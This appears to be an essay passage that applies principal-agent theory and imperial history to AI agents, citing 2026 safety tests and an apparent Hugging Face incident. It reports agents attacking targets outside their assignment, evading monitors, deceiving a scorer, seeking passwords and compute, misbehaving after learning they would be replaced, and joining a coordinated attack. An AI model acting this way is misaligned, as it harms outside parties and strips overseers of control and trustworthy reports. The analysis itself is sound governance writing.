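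The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulations with GPT-6 Astra, the model underlying the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that it completed a cyberattack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs. The figure was 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. In some runs the agent went ahead even though its instructions said that anything not listed was off limits. In its reasoning, it sometimes acknowledged this rule but argued that the action was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it. AISI had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

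According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in its tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, which its security team discovered after noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) counts 19 such actions, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Unclear instructions may have been partly to blame. OpenAI points out that AISI had named some systems as off limits but had not told the agents what they could use the open internet for.

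OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra are much more favourable. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether an agent oversteps its task when the task is very hard or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* puts the rate of overstepping at 48.2 percent for Sol without its usual safeguards and zero for Astra.

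| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: simulated attacks outside the assignment | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: going beyond a hard or impossible task | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI: serious flags on coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

The newer model is clearly worse on AISI's test and clearly better on both of OpenAI's. The tests put the agents in different situations, so all three results could be correct. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on situations like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, and this training might not carry over to other kinds of temptation. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong commentary, objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from the number of flags on everyday tasks. The objection seems fair to me, as a Roman general's conduct in quiet years was similarly weak evidence of what he would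 do when the throne fell vacant.

OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded in evading OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI stresses that this evidence comes mostly from tests in which researchers asked for evasion. But the argument for AI agents relied on cheap checking to raise *p*, the chance of catching a disobedient agent. Here *p* seems to have fallen as the agent became more capable.

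### What pay and punishment cannot do

Some economists and lawyers think that delegating to AI recreates the principal-agent problem. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent and whether it may hand work to other agents. A governor ordered to pacify a province had the same kind of discretion.

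The problem can also arise between AI agents, when one divides a task among others. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the supervising agent is in a ruler's position. Its subordinates have read things it has not, it cannot easily predict their behavior from their weights, and they may not reveal the reasoning behind their answers.

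The usual remedy is to pay for results. In one example, the owner of a gold mine cannot see how hard the miner works. The mine yields either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the $2,000 find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage the miner does not work hard, and the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for each $2,000 find gives the miner enough reason to work hard and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

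The bonus works because the miner has a use for money. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on AI agents, which act very fast, operate on a huge scale and make decisions that people cannot interpret. It is also unclear what would serve as an AI agent's premium *w*.

An AI agent's closest equivalent to an official's pay is the score that developers use to reward a model in training. But an agent trained this way may learn to satisfy the scorer instead of doing the job. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents worked on deceiving the scorer, much like the Uzbek officials who reported cotton harvests that never happened.

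Threatening AI agents may even backfire. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which models misbehaved after learning of plans to replace them, and recalled generals were dangerous for a similar reason.

### Fifty governors and fifty copies

An AI agent has no children to provide for and no estate to retire to, which removes two of the conditions that made human officials more loyal to the places they governed than to the ruler. But it may still leave something to a successor. The agent that started the message board in July, for example, passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and more time left. In METR's sample, 66 of the 100 agents were interested in passwords or computing resources that could give them a means of acting independently. Such independent means were the only condition present every time a group of slave soldiers or eunuchs took power.

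A developer can also retrain an agent, whereas no emperor could change the character of all his governors at once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that after the Hugging Face incident, the company paused some training for two weeks and strengthened both its security and its alignment training. If such a correction works, every copy of the new model has it. But an update can also make every copy less faithful. GPT-6.1 Astra became worse at staying within its limits while it improved at other things.

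Human governors differed from one another, while thousands of AI agents may run on one set of weights. Suppose that each of 50 governors has a 2 percent chance of defecting in any year, and that they decide independently. The chance that all 50 stay loyal is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36 percent, which leaves a 64 percent chance of at least one defection. Now suppose that 50 identical copies of an AI governor also have a 2 percent chance of failing each year, but always fail together:

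| | 50 independent governors | 50 copies that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected defections per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one defection in a year | 64% | 2% |
| Chance of losing five or more provinces in a year | 0.3% | 2% |
| Chance of losing all 50 in a year | Almost zero | 2% |
| Chance of 20 years without a defection | Almost zero | 67% |

On average, the ruler loses one province a year whether his governors are independent or copies of one AI. With independent governors, he usually has more than 45 loyal provinces from which to recover the others, as Aurelian used the rest of the Roman Empire to recover Gaul and the East. If all the copies fail, he has no loyal provinces left. He also gets no warning and no practice at recovering provinces. After 20 peaceful years he may conclude that his AI governors are perfectly safe, but even with a 2 percent risk of failure every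 year, he had a two in three chance of seeing no failure in that time.

Real copies would probably fall between these extremes. In AISI's simulations, the same model attacked targets outside its assignment in some runs and not in others. If 50 copies each independently had a 29.2 percent chance of doing so, we would expect about 15 to attack such targets. But agents that can communicate may behave much more alike. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began. More than 90 percent of them soon joined the attack.

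A ruler could reduce this risk by using several models, as Forethought recommends, but he would still have to keep them from cooperating. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) notes that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack and accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. However, GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same company as the other model involved.
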